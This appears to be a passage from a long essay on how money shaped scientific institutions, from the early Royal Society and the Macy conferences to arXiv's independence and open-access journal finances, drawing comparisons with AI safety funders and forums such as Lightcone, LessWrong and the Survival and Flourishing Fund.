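Scientists faced most of these choices about money long before AI safety existed. The Royal Society of London and the Paris Academy of Sciences both date from the 1660s. At first, the Royal Society relied on its members' dues, while the French crown paid the Academy's researchers.

### Dues in London, salaries in Paris

The Academy was a small group of government-paid researchers, while the Royal Society was much larger and almost entirely amateur. In *The Social Basis and Changing Fortunes of an Early Scientific Institution*, Hunter (1976) counts 131 Royal Society members in 1663 and 228 by 1669.

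From 1662 a commoner paid £2 to join the Royal Society and a peer paid £5. Each member then owed a shilling a week, or £2 12s a year. If all 228 members had paid, the Society would have collected about £593 a year, but it got much less. In 1666 members paid about £241 of the £866 they owed, which included old debts. In 1672 they paid about £139 of the £1,957 they owed.

The Royal Society hoped that Charles II would give it a regular income. He granted it some proceeds of the Irish land settlement, but the grant came to nothing. He also gave it Chelsea College, which led to nearly twenty years of legal disputes before the Society sold it back to the crown in 1682.

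The Royal Society could pay only a few people, such as Robert Hooke, who demonstrated experiments at meetings, and its secretary, Henry Oldenburg. When it wanted Nehemiah Grew to study the anatomy of plants, it had to ask members for extra subscriptions. A plan to build a college failed, and experiments at meetings became rarer, partly because there was no money for them. According to *Making public ahead of print*, these experiments had disappeared by the early 1750s, and members listened to papers instead.

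The Society chose its own subjects, but because it relied on dues, it was under pressure to attract an audience to its meetings. Hunter thinks it sometimes spent too much time on unproductive experiments and on topics of wide popular interest. It also admitted noblemen above the rank of baron without scrutiny, because their names made science look respectable. Many members lost interest and stopped paying, and the Society expelled more than sixty in 1682 and 1685.

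In the later eighteenth century, the Paris academicians sometimes spent a year or more on an outsider's paper, checking the experiments and asking for new ones, according to *A History of Scientific Journals* (Fyfe, Moxham and colleagues, 2022). The Royal Society's committee usually just voted on a short summary, and a paper could appear within six months. The Academy also had to judge inventions for the king, who awarded patents. The Royal Society had no such duty, and made it a rule "never to give their opinion, as a body, upon any subject".

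Britain's AI Security Institute is a little like the Paris Academy, since a government pays its researchers and expects them to test things. But the Academy covered many sciences and published its own journal, while the Institute works on a single technology. Since losing Open Philanthropy's support, Lightcone has been more like the Royal Society, because it relies on individuals who may stop paying. Unlike the Society's members, though, its donors never promised a fixed sum. It also has far fewer large donors than the Society had members, so losing one matters much more than losing a member who owed £2 12s.

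### A private journal and its takeover

Oldenburg started the *Philosophical Transactions*, now the world's longest-running scientific journal, in March 1665 to help make a living. The Royal Society licensed it, which spared him the close scrutiny censors normally gave periodicals. But the Society contributed no money and very little of the early content. Only one of the ten items in the first issue came from its own work.

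Two London booksellers agreed to pay Oldenburg £3 for each printed sheet. Twelve two-sheet issues a year would have earned him £72, more than a lecturer at Gresham College received. Then plague drove book buyers out of the city, and the booksellers tried to renegotiate. In 1667 Oldenburg complained that the journal had never brought in more than £40 a year, which was little more than the rent on his house.

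After Oldenburg died in 1677, other secretaries of the Society ran the journal at their own risk. Almost all of its editors before 1752 were rich enough to cover its losses, according to the University of St Andrews' *How much money did the Philosophical Transactions make?*. LessWrong similarly depended on a few people's willingness to maintain it in its early years. Organisations eventually took over both, LessWrong because it had lost most of its activity and the *Transactions* because it had become an embarrassment, although it was still appearing regularly.

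The writer John Hill had ridiculed the papers in the *Transactions*, and readers assumed that the Society had approved them. When the editor, Cromwell Mortimer, died in January 1752, the Society's ruling Council took only about a month to agree to take over the journal. Hill had wanted a committee of ordinary members, without the president or secretaries, to choose the papers, but the Council gave itself the job. Its members voted by secret ballot so that they could reject a colleague's paper without starting a quarrel.

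Outsiders still needed a member to submit their papers, so someone as unpopular as Hill had no way to submit one. The Alignment Forum also lets only members post directly, but other researchers can still post on LessWrong.

### Two centuries of subsidised printing

The Council seems to have taken over the journal without estimating what it would cost. Every member who had paid their dues could now have a free copy, and the Society raised its joining fee from two guineas to five to help pay for this. John Ward, a Council member, then calculated that the first volume would make about £10, but he had counted the joining fees as income. Without them, it would have lost about £34. He had also assumed that 450 copies would sell, and far fewer did.

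By 1765 the Society had spent £2,209 on producing the journal and earned £964 from sales. The losses grew over the next century, as Fyfe, in *Journals, learned societies and money*, shows from the Society's own financial reviews:

| Period | Average annual loss on the *Transactions* | Share of the Society's income |
|---|---|---|
| 1754–1765 | £113 | 9% |
| 1835–1845 | £527 | 17% |
| 1847–1851 | £894 | 31% |
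| 1886–1892 | £1,665 | 24% |

These figures compare production costs with sales, and leave out joining fees.

The Society accepted the losses because the journal improved the Society's reputation, gave people a reason to remain members and made a good gift. Other academies often sent their own publications in return, which filled the Society's library. By the 1840s the Society was giving away about 60 copies a year to institutions. By the early twentieth century, 465 institutions received its publications free, according to the University of St Andrews' *How many copies of Transactions circulated out-of-commerce?*.

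The Society could afford to be generous because it had savings. A review in 1846–47 recommended investing half of any annual surplus, and by the 1890s investments provided 60 percent of its income. LessWrong also gives its contents away to serve a mission, but its operator, Lightcone, has no such savings. Lightcone needs $2 million a year, and covering 60 percent of that would take $30 million in investments earning 4 percent. Age explains some of the difference, since the Royal Society was over 180 years old at the time of that review and LessWrong is 17.

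### Public money, divided by researchers

In 1850 the Royal Society began distributing the Government Grant, £1,000 a year from the British government to support individual researchers. Many scientists then had no paid research post and covered their own costs. The first round initially attracted only 11 applications, all from fellows (members) of the Society, according to the Royal Society's *Funding Victorian science* (2021).

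The government got expert advice on how to spend the money, and researchers got help without officials choosing their subjects. But ministers could still stop paying, and in 1855 they withdrew the grant. Earl Granville acknowledged in the House of Lords that a scientific colleague had reason for "surprise and some indignation" (Hansard's *The grant to the Royal Society* records the debate). In the House of Commons, the MP James Heywood said the Society saw the grant as aid to science, not charity, according to Hansard. The government later resumed the grant, and the Society went on awarding grants until at least 1914.

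A committee of researchers that gives money to researchers invites suspicions of favouritism. All the early applicants were fellows, which isn't evidence of an unfair decision, since outsiders may not have heard of the grant or thought it worth applying. But outsiders could reasonably doubt that their applications would be treated equally.

The Society's Council eventually resolved not to consider applications from members of the committee that awarded the money. Officials seem to have been surprised. In *Letter from Norman MacLeod of the Science and Art Department, South Kensington*, MacLeod told the Society that his superiors hoped it had not misunderstood their wishes, so the rule probably came from the researchers and not from the government. The researchers did not always agree among themselves. The committee once adopted a resolution by the astronomer John Herschel on how to distribute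 the grants, but the Council opposed it, according to a letter catalogued by Epsilon, an online collection of scientists' correspondence.

*Funding scientific research* (2026), a dataset from the University of St Andrews, makes it easier to investigate whether fellows had an advantage. It lists grants from 1850 to 1914, with each recipient's age and whether they were a fellow. If fellows received most of the money, that wouldn't prove favouritism, because the Society increasingly elected people for their research. A fair test would also need the rejected applications, to see whether non-fellows with equally good proposals did worse.

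The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also asks people from the field to divide up somebody else's money, but its recusal rule is looser, because an evaluator's organisation can still receive money allocated by the other evaluators. Two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were evaluators in 2025. If SFF had copied the Royal Society's ban and applied it to organisations, the institute would have had to give up either its grant or both seats.

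A ban like that would do harm in AI safety, where many of the people who know enough to judge projects also run them. The Royal Society had hundreds of fellows to choose from. It was also distributing taxpayers' money, so Parliament could ask questions about the spending, whereas SFF answers mainly to Jaan Tallinn.

### The Macy conferences on cybernetics

Funders sometimes organise meetings themselves. The Macy Foundation, an American charity that then mainly supported medical research, organised and paid for ten conferences in New York between 1946 and 1953. The conferences helped establish cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines, living things and societies.

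Frank Fremont-Smith, the foundation's medical director, organised the series with the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch, according to *The Macy Conferences on Cybernetics*. The first meeting lasted two days. The attendance list published by the American Society for Cybernetics has a core group of 21 people and one guest. The core group included Fremont-Smith, the mathematicians John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener, and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Fremont-Smith told the group that the foundation would plan more meetings if this one excited them enough that they wanted to meet again.

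The funder's representative therefore helped run the meetings, sat among the participants, and could decide whether another would be held. This gave the funder much more influence than a company gets by sponsoring an academic conference.

The foundation wanted to encourage work across the social, behavioural and medical sciences, and the mix of guests fits that aim. *The Macy Conferences on Cybernetics* describes the series as an attempt to bring the tools of the physical sciences into other fields. Without the foundation's money, anthropologists and psychiatrists might have taken much longer to meet the mathematicians working on feedback.

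The foundation is less likely to have supplied the ideas. Wiener and two other members of the core group, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow, had already published on feedback in 1943. Wiener had not yet introduced the word "cybernetics" when the first conference met, and the organisers changed the title of the series repeatedly. The group seems to have worked out its subject as it went along rather than followed a foundation's plan. The money probably affected who took up the ideas more than it affected their content.

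Several AI safety meetings, such as FAR.AI's workshops and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, are also small and invitation-only, but their organisers are usually separate from their funders. At the Curve, an annual gathering in Berkeley, funders attend as guests. Foresight Institute is closer to the Macy model because it both funds its hubs and chooses who works there. But its hubs house many projects all year round, rather than bringing together one group of about twenty people repeatedly.

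The Macy Foundation later moved most of its support to medical education, according to the American Society for Cybernetics. Even a successful series of meetings may lose its funder when the funder's interests change.

### How journals became a source of income

By the 1890s the Royal Society was struggling to pay for all the papers it published. Its secretary, Lord Rayleigh, told the government in 1895 that nobody could publish scientific research journals on an ordinary commercial basis. The government agreed to an annual grant for learned societies' publications, which the Royal Society distributed. The grant had reached £26,000 by 1954.

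The Society's own costs were rising too fast for this to be enough. Fyfe (2021), in *Self-help for learned journals*, reports that between 1949 and 1952 the Society's journals grew from 3,700 to 5,460 pages a year, and their production costs rose from about £16,000 to more than £35,000. Cambridge University Press, which printed and sold the journals, announced that it could no longer subsidise learned societies.

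David Martin, the Society's executive secretary, responded by setting up an in-house sales team. The Society raised prices, gave away far fewer copies and looked for buyers in North America. Its sales income rose from £27,500 in 1953 to £58,500 in 1955. Martin also warned another society that owing too much to the government might endanger its independence.

In 1955 the Nuffield Foundation, a charity founded by a car manufacturer, set aside £20,000 to help other societies become self-supporting. It paid for publicity, made loans and hired a retired publisher, Frank Morley, to advise them. Societies that wanted help had to show they were doing what they could to stabilize their finances. The foundation's committee refused to pay for an index to the *Journal of Animal Ecology* unless it was likely to improve the journal's finances.

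The Chemical Society's journal is an example of how this change affected readers. Between 1949 and 1959, the society raised the price from £1 10s to £8 for members, and from £5 to £20 for everyone else. More than three quarters of its British members stopped taking their own copies, but subscriptions from non-members, mostly libraries, rose by almost half. The journal sold 900 fewer copies overall but covered its costs.

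SFF's matching pledges are similarly meant to push organisations to find money elsewhere. They can't have the same result at LessWrong, because the societies had journals that libraries would buy, while LessWrong is free to read. Lighthaven is a better candidate for matching pledges because it already charges its users.

The Royal Society's publishing surplus rose from around 20 percent of publishing income in the mid-2000s to around 50 percent by the mid-2010s, according to Fyfe and colleagues. This gave it over £3 million a year to spend as it liked. Learned societies used such surpluses, along with money from other sources, to pay for conferences, research grants and public lectures.

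The surplus also gave the Society a financial interest in how people got access to research. In 2005 Britain's public research funders decided that researchers they supported should put free copies of their papers online. The Society warned that changes like this could cost learned societies the income that paid for their other work. Within two weeks, 46 of its fellows accused it in an open letter of putting publishers' concerns, including its own, ahead of the needs of science. Its president, Martin Rees, replied that nobody had yet shown the alternatives to be viable in the long run.

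Both sides had a point. If subscriptions had collapsed, some societies would have had to cut useful work. But the Royal Society had once given its journals away to spread knowledge, and was now defending a system that kept many readers out. It eventually changed its position, and in 2020 its Council agreed to make four more journals, including both series of the *Proceedings*, entirely free to read over the next five years. By 2021 more than half of the articles the Society published were free to read.

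Many other societies are in a similar position, and their treasurers worry about whether journals will still provide an income, according to Social Science Space's *Rethinking the link between learned societies and academic journals* (2023). Large societies also have salaries to pay. *Mastodon over Mammon*, which argues for public ownership of scholarly publishing, notes that the ten best-paid staff of the American Psychological Association together receive more than $4 million a year. At the American Anthropological Association, management and governance take 29 percent of annual revenue. Whether or not the staff are overpaid, a society with such commitments can't easily give up a major source of income, even if doing so would help its field.

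AI safety venues have no comparable income from journals, but Lightcone's 3 percent fee on grants made through Lightcone Commons could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. On all of the roughly $24 million that donors provisionally offered for the first round, the fee would bring in $720,000, more than a third of what Lightcone needs from donors in a year. Lightcone would then have a financial reason to defend this way of distributing grants, even if a better one appeared. The Royal Society's fellows elect its Council, so they can replace leaders who care too much about income. LessWrong's users can complain in public, but they have no vote on who runs Lightcone.

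## arXiv: from a host university to its own board

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is the world's largest preprint server, with more than three million papers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. AI safety researchers post much of their technical work there. Unlike the Royal Society, arXiv has never had subscription income to protect. It charges neither readers nor authors, so its money has always had to come from others.

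### A laboratory computer and a university library

In 1989 the physicist Joanne Cohn began emailing unpublished string theory papers to colleagues. Paul Ginsparg of Los Alamos National Laboratory automated the service in 1991, creating arXiv, and ran it on a computer under a desk. About ten papers arrived each month, so it needed hardly any money. Ginsparg took arXiv to Cornell University when he became a professor there in 2001, and Cornell's library maintained it, according to Physics Today (2026).

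By then arXiv was receiving about 3,000 papers a month. In January 2010 the library started looking for a way to share the cost with the libraries and laboratories that benefited most, according to a press release on Digital Scholarship. It chose a voluntary membership fee. The Cornell Daily Sun (2012) reported that the 200 institutions that downloaded the most papers fell into three tiers, and that the top tier paid the most.

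The Simons Foundation, a charity started by the hedge fund manager Jim Simons and his wife Marilyn, began supporting arXiv in 2011. For 2013 to 2017 it offered $50,000 a year unconditionally and up to $300,000 a year to match membership fees, according to infoDOCKET's *Cornell University Library Receives Grant From Simons Foundation* (2012). Vence reported in The Scientist that Cornell added $75,000 a year and that 174 institutions in 22 countries pledged support. The projected budget for 2013 was $788,742. If Simons paid the full match, it covered 44 percent of that budget, Cornell covered 10 percent, and the members were left to cover about 46 percent.

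Downloads became a poor basis for fees during the pandemic, because arXiv had estimated them from each institution's internet addresses and researchers were working from home. According to its *Submission Data FAQ*, arXiv stopped providing download figures and now counts the papers that each institution's researchers submit. The fee table in *Membership* lists $5,000 a year for the 100 institutions with the most submissions, $2,500 for the next 400 and $1,000 for the rest. arXiv guaranteed those fees only until 2024. Institutions can also become "Champions" by paying $10,000 or more.

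These fees can't support arXiv at its present size. *Our Members* listed about 230 institutions in October 2025. If each had paid $10,000, the fees would have covered 34 percent of arXiv's $6.7 million annual costs, and 270 members would have covered 40 percent. The real figure is much lower. If the 25 Champions paid $10,000 each, 53 other large contributors $5,000, 94 frequent submitters $2,500 and 57 smaller members $1,000, the total would be about $807,000, or 12 percent of costs, before discounts for institutions that join as a group.

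A university that stops paying loses public thanks, some statistics and the chance to serve on arXiv's advisory councils, but its researchers can still read and submit papers as before. arXiv therefore has the same problem as LessWrong, which people can also read without paying, though arXiv can ask for money from librarians who have budgets for such services.

### Why arXiv left Cornell

arXiv's costs doubled in the two years to June 2025, and grants paid for nearly all of the increase:

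| $ million, year to 30 June | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts and member contributions | 1.27 | 1.66 |
| Cornell's contribution in kind | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Grants from foundations and agencies | 0.53 | 3.67 |
| Other income | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total income | 2.69 | 6.41 |
| Costs | 3.36 | 6.71 |
| Deficit | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The 2025 deficit was $297,000, which was 4 percent of costs and less than half the deficit of two years earlier. It would have been a weak reason to leave if Cornell had been willing to keep covering it, but Cornell was cutting its own budget as it faced funding cuts from the Trump administration. Greg Morrisett, who oversaw arXiv as dean of Cornell Tech, Cornell's New York City campus, told Physics Today that Cornell Tech would not have the money to cover future deficits.

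Morrisett also thought Cornell's name put donors off. Some organisations, especially in Europe and Asia, would rather pay a nonprofit directly than rely on an American university to pass the money on to arXiv. Universities also struggle to match the salaries good software engineers can earn elsewhere, and arXiv needed them because it was rewriting its old code and moving three million papers to the cloud.

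People had discussed making arXiv independent for more than a decade, Morrisett said in an interview with Jones (2026), so Cornell's cuts probably explain the timing better than they explain the idea. Ginsparg argues that a university exists mainly for its own students, staff and alumni, and that a free service for the world's scientists is a sideline. That argument for leaving would apply even without budget cuts. Cornell had already moved arXiv twice in 2019, from the library to its computing college and then to Cornell Tech.

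arXiv became an independent nonprofit on July 1, 2026. Independence also has a price, because Cornell's contribution in kind covered things like administration, office space and utilities. That contribution and the deficit together came to $1.1 million in 2025, or 17 percent of costs. arXiv is still using Cornell Tech's offices for now.

### What a paper costs and who pays

At 24,000 submissions a month, arXiv handles 288,000 a year:

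$6,700,000 ÷ 288,000 ≈ $23 per submission.

arXiv's cost per paper is low partly because its moderators are volunteers. If they spent an average of five minutes on each paper and were paid $50 an hour, each paper would cost about $4 more. arXiv also doesn't organise peer review or host discussion. LessWrong's online budget of $1.4 million works out at about $156 per post, at the rate people were posting in November 2025. Much of the difference pays for moderating debates and for the software that supports them.

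Authors could presumably afford $23, but Morrisett told Jones that arXiv did not expect to introduce user fees, sponsored content or advertising. It has turned to large donors instead. In September 2026 it announced $17.2 million from Simons Foundation International, the trading company XTX Markets and the Siegel Family Endowment. Boboris (2026), on arXiv's blog, describes the money as lasting three to five years, so its importance depends on how fast arXiv spends it:

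| | Per year | Share of 2025 costs | Share of the $8.8 million budget for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over three years | $5.7 million | 86% | 65% |
| Over five years | $3.4 million | 51% | 39% |

On either schedule, arXiv could not easily replace these donors. All three fortunes come from computerised trading, so one bad period for that industry could affect them together. The donors' money can at least pay for general operations. By contrast, the $7 million that Schmidt Sciences and NASA awarded in 2025 was for finishing the move to new technology and helping readers discover papers, according to Price (2025), in *Repositories*.

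In May 2026, before the three donors' names were public, Ivan Oransky of the Simons Foundation said arXiv had raised enough for its first three years of independence. Simons and two other foundations had therefore made the long-term commitments he described before the split. These commitments fit Morrisett's view that donors prefer an independent nonprofit, but Simons had been willing to fund arXiv through Cornell for 15 years.

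Companies also contribute, and arXiv's *Our Supporters* lists Google as a gold sponsor and Microsoft Research as a silver one. *Funding Support* suggests that a company contribute $10,000 to $200,000 a year, in money or services. Since $200,000 is only 3 percent of the 2025 costs, arXiv could survive losing any one sponsor at that level.

### The new board

Cornell and the Simons Foundation are arXiv's founding members, a legal role they can hold until July 31, 2031. Each appoints four directors, and the full board may add up to four more, according to arXiv's *Board of Directors*. Neither founder's appointees can outvote the other's, though either group could presumably block a decision that needs a majority. If the board added four more directors, one founder's appointees could no longer do that alone.

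Five of the first eight directors work for the founders. Morrisett and two colleagues come from Cornell, while Oransky, who chairs the board, and Greg Gabadadze, its executive vice president, come from Simons. The other three are senior physicists in Tokyo, Trieste and Barcelona. Directors can serve up to four consecutive three-year terms, so someone appointed in 2026 could stay until 2038, long after the founders give up their powers.

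The board chooses the chief executive, who runs arXiv day to day. The first is Penelope Lewis, a chemist and former chief publishing officer at AIP Publishing, part of the American Institute of Physics (Price (2026) reproduces the announcement). Lewis started in August.

Three councils advise the chief executive. The Science Advisory Council represents researchers, the Institutions Advisory Council represents librarians and publishing specialists, and the Editorial Advisory Council sets standards for moderation. According to UKSG, arXiv split an older scientific board in two, and the Editorial Advisory Council took over part of its work. Council members should normally come from institutions that pay membership fees. The chief executive approves every appointment and, together with arXiv's senior staff, can change the councils' rules. Researchers who use arXiv can therefore give advice through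 the councils, but they have no vote.

### How arXiv decides what to accept

In its early years arXiv relied on its authors' fear of embarrassment, since they were professional researchers who would lose their colleagues' respect if they posted bad work. It still trusts authors to some extent. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, says in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that a moderator usually just glances at the title and abstract, and often knows the people involved. New authors get a closer look. Moderators put a small share of papers on hold because the papers may be in the wrong category, out of scope or nonsense.

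AI-written papers have put this system under strain. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets. It has responded with four main restrictions:

| Date | New rule |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must already have passed peer review at a journal or conference |
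| January 2026 | A new author needs an endorsement from an established one; an academic email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit careless AI-generated material may face a one-year ban |
| October 2026 | Nobody may submit more than two papers a month or have more than three under consideration |

The endorsement rule seems to have helped. Morrisett told Jones that it had brought only a handful of complaints and that moderators were rejecting fewer papers. But rejections might also fall if good newcomers gave up before submitting.

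In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the submission limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the Editorial Advisory Council, said a small proportion of authors were taking up so much of the moderators' time that everyone else's papers could wait days or weeks (Gault, 2026).

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has let its volunteers' spare time determine how much science gets published each month. Somebody whose AI agents run analyses overnight may have good results more often than twice a month, and rejected papers also count towards the limit. The objection has some force for small, very productive teams. But the limit applies to each person, not to arXiv as a whole, and 20,182 people submitting two papers each would match September's record. It also counts only against the person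 who submits the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

### What this means for AI safety essays

The 2025 rule on position papers probably matters more to AI safety than the submission limit. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting new results. Moderators previously accepted such papers in computer science at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. arXiv announced the change in *Attention Authors* (2025). In a press release covered by 404 Media, it described the change as stricter enforcement of old rules and blamed a surge of papers that AI had made fast and easy to write.

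An interpretability paper with experiments can still go straight to arXiv. An essay about how advanced AI might deceive its developers, or why a company's safety plan would fail, may have to pass peer review first. *Embedded Agency*, the LessWrong series on agent foundations, also appeared on arXiv in 2019. It mostly describes unsolved problems, so a moderator today could reasonably treat it as a position paper. Some machine learning conferences have tracks for such papers, but missing a deadline can mean waiting another year.

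Even before the 2026 rules, researchers outside universities needed an endorsement if they had no academic email address, and they may not know anyone who can give one. They would also have to rewrite a forum post to look like a scientific paper. LessWrong requires neither an endorsement nor peer review, although its moderators reject many first submissions.

Some authors can avoid the rule by posting to a university repository. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, invited Stanford's computer scientists to post their position papers there and get a permanent identifier immediately. The identifier makes a paper easy to cite, but fewer people look for new work in a university repository than on arXiv.

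arXiv's rule therefore gives AI safety's own forums, and the people who fund them, more influence over agendas that proceed mainly by argument. Researchers who run experiments could lose LessWrong and still reach their colleagues through arXiv. For someone working on agent foundations, losing it would be much worse.

### Have donors influenced moderation?

There is no public evidence that a donor has ever influenced which papers arXiv accepts. Outsiders would find such influence hard to detect, though, because arXiv, unlike LessWrong, doesn't publish its rejected submissions. A researcher with access to those submissions could check whether moderators were harsher on papers that criticise Google than on similar papers about companies that give arXiv nothing.

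Submissions had doubled in two years, which is enough to explain the submission limit without any influence from donors. arXiv had also been tightening its rules for almost a year when the limit came into force, eight days after it announced the $17.2 million. Some of that money will pay for dealing with AI-generated content, and the donors are more likely to affect moderation by paying for better software than by asking for particular decisions.

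The position paper rule happens to keep out some essays that criticise AI companies, including arXiv's sponsors. But it would be of little use to a company that wanted to suppress criticism, because it also keeps out essays that praise AI companies, and critics with experimental results can still post.

Simons can influence arXiv more directly than any company can. It appoints half the directors, and its adviser chairs the board. The board chooses the chief executive, who approves the people who set moderation standards. Oransky co-founded Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, so he might well favour stricter standards even if Simons had no opinion.

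In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million programme to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are its partners, and OpenAI pledged $5 million of the total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI's online collection of mathematical manuscripts had 719 entries that month. If arXiv's board has to decide how to treat papers written by AI companies' models, the directors who work for Simons will have a good reason to recuse themselves.

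## Open-access publishing: what changes with who pays

Unlike arXiv, journals organise peer review, and open-access journals have to fund it without charging readers. Authors can pay a fee for each article, libraries can share the cost, or a foundation can cover it. A few machine learning journals need hardly any money because volunteers do the work.

### Why author fees reward volume

Authors normally pay an article processing charge only if the journal accepts their paper, but the journal also spends money on papers it rejects. Suppose it receives *N* submissions, spends *r* dollars assessing each one and accepts a fraction *a* of them. Each accepted paper costs another *p* dollars to publish and brings in a fee *F*. The journal's surplus is

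*N* × [*a*(*F* − *p*) − *r*].

A journal with 10,000 submissions, a $2,000 fee, and costs of $300 to assess a paper and $500 to publish one would have these results:

| Share accepted | Fee income | Costs | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.0 million | $3.25 million | −$2.25 million |
| 20% | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $0 |
| 30% | $6.0 million | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |

Each extra paper the journal accepts earns it $1,500, because it has already paid for the assessment. To break even while accepting only 5 percent of submissions, it would have to charge $6,500 (*p* + *r*/*a*). A journal that accepts too many weak papers collects the fees first, though it may eventually lose its reputation and its authors.

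Special issues are a quick way for a publisher to get more papers. Guest editors choose a theme and invite colleagues to contribute, so the publisher needs few extra staff. *The Strain on Scientific Publishing* (Hanson et al., 2024) found that some publishers had grown by hosting many special issues, which published articles unusually fast.

Wiley, a large commercial publisher, bought one such company, Hindawi, for $298 million in 2021. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake or worthless papers to researchers who need publications, had placed many of these papers in Hindawi's special issues. When Wiley paused the special issues in late 2022 to investigate, it lost about $9 million in revenue in one quarter. It retracted more than 8,000 Hindawi articles in 2023 and decided to drop the Hindawi name. Paper mills also target subscription journals, so fees are not the whole explanation, but relying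 on fees made it expensive for Wiley to pause publication and investigate.

Depending on volume can also hurt a publisher when authors go elsewhere. The Public Library of Science (PLOS), a nonprofit, launched its first two journals with a five-year, $9 million grant from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. According to Mantell, writing for SciDev.Net, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute also promised to cover publication costs for its 350 researchers. PLOS later came to depend almost entirely on author fees, mostly from one journal, *PLOS ONE*, which accepts sound research without judging its importance.

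*PLOS ONE*'s output peaked in 2013. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is PLOS Running Out of Time* (2019) reported that PLOS's savings had fallen to $11 million by 2018. It also reported that PLOS published 11 percent fewer papers that year but spent 8 percent more on staff. PLOS ran a $6.3 million deficit in 2018. In 2019 it cut its expenses by a fifth and made a surplus of $1.1 million, according to PLOS's *2019 financial overview*.

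PLOS's finances are now much stronger. Its *Financial overview* for 2025 shows revenue of $49.2 million and a surplus of $3.6 million. Author fees supplied 77 percent of the revenue, and agreements with institutions supplied 17 percent. PLOS also gave authors $7.2 million in fee assistance, or 16 percent of what it would otherwise have charged.

PLOS wants to replace per-article fees with another way of paying. But its fee income rose 22 percent in 2025, from $31.0 million (PLOS, *Consolidated Financial Statements*, 2026), so an alternative now has more income to replace.

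### Sharing the cost among institutions

Libraries that jointly pay for a free journal can stop paying and still read it, as arXiv's members can. Peer Community In, a nonprofit where researchers review preprints at no charge to authors or readers, relies on many small public subsidies. Its *2025 PCI’s finances and article costs* lists 99 of them, worth €301,000 in total, up from about €50,000 in 2019. The average subsidy is about €3,000, so losing one that size would reduce this income by only 1 percent.

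That protects well against one funder changing its mind, but not against many institutions saving money at once. If 30 of the 99 withdrew, Peer Community In would lose about €90,000, though each institution might think its own €3,000 made no difference. In *Foreword* (2026), Invest in Open Infrastructure, a nonprofit that studies funding for free research services, describes dozens of universities cutting memberships of $5,000 or $10,000 without knowing what others in the same consortium were doing.

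Some publishers use a system called Subscribe to Open, which gives libraries a reason to keep paying. The publisher makes a year's articles free only if enough existing subscribers renew, so a library that cancels risks losing access. Lightcone's warning that it might close put similar pressure on LessWrong's donors, but repeating that warning every year would worry the forum's writers.

### eLife and its founders

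The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Max Planck Society and the Wellcome Trust, three major funders of biomedical research, created the journal eLife in 2012. At first they covered its costs and authors paid nothing. They renewed their support in 2016 for a second five-year term, according to the Max Planck Society's *eLife Annual Report 2016* (2017), and eLife started charging authors in 2017.

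In 2023 eLife stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review. It now publishes every paper it sends to reviewers, along with their comments and an assessment of the paper's importance and evidence. eLife earns more by sending more papers to review, so the financial incentive now applies when editors choose which papers to review.

Because of the change, eLife lost its impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Clarivate, which calculates the impact factor, objected that eLife was publishing papers its reviewers had not endorsed. eLife accepted partial listing in Clarivate's database rather than change its model, according to The Publication Plan's *Over 100 institutions back eLife’s reviewed preprint model* (2025).

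Rodgers and Pattinson, two of eLife's senior staff, report that submissions to the journal fell from 6,396 in 2024 to 2,853 in 2025. They fell by 18 percent in Britain, 40 percent in the United States and 80 percent in China. The differences fit eLife's explanation that some countries still rely heavily on impact factors to judge researchers. More than 100 institutions, over 95 percent of those that replied, told eLife that they still considered its papers when assessing researchers. But institutions that no longer did may have been less likely to reply, and Rodgers and Pattinson acknowledge that departments don't always follow their institution's policy.

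eLife sent 35 percent of submissions to review in 2025, up from 27 percent. Its editors say in eLife's *Scientific Publishing* that it now receives fewer weak papers. An editor short of fees would also have a reason to be less selective, but the ratings that reviewers gave published papers hardly changed. This supports the editors' explanation, although the reviewers may have adjusted their standards to the papers they saw.

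eLife's revenue fell 21 percent to £5.2 million in 2025, according to eLife's *Annual Report*. Fee income fell 22 percent, but because grants supplied more than half of the journal's money, this cost it only 9 percent of its revenue. The same fall in fees would have cost PLOS about 17 percent. The rest of eLife's loss came mainly from grants, as some work for Wellcome had ended on schedule.

eLife cut spending enough to make a surplus of £109,000, but it has little to fall back on. eLife had net assets of £1.1 million at the end of 2024, enough for about 11 weeks of spending at the 2025 rate. In March 2026 it announced £2.4 million from Wellcome over three years for eLife Pathways, which will build open publishing infrastructure.

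The grants helped eLife give up its impact factor, a risk that a journal funded by fees could hardly have taken. But the grants did not protect young researchers whose employers judge them by impact factors, and many of these researchers seem to have published elsewhere.

### The Gates Foundation stops paying fees

Since January 1, 2025, the Gates Foundation has refused to pay article processing charges for the research it funds. FASEB's *Gates Foundation Revises Open Access Policy* quotes the new policy, which makes grantees and their co-authors responsible for any fees. They must post a preprint that anyone can reuse, but they no longer have to make the journal version free to read.

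The Gates Foundation had required open access since 2015. Farley, in *Why the Gates Foundation Abandoned Article Processing Charges*, explains that more papers became free, but costs rose sharply and commercial publishers gained more control over the system. The Gates Foundation (2024) also argued that high fees often limit open-access publishing to the best-funded researchers. Refusing to pay those fees does not help a grantee who has no other money and wants to publish in a journal that charges them. That grantee can still publish behind a paywall and share the preprint, but its readers may not get the corrections that reviewers asked for.

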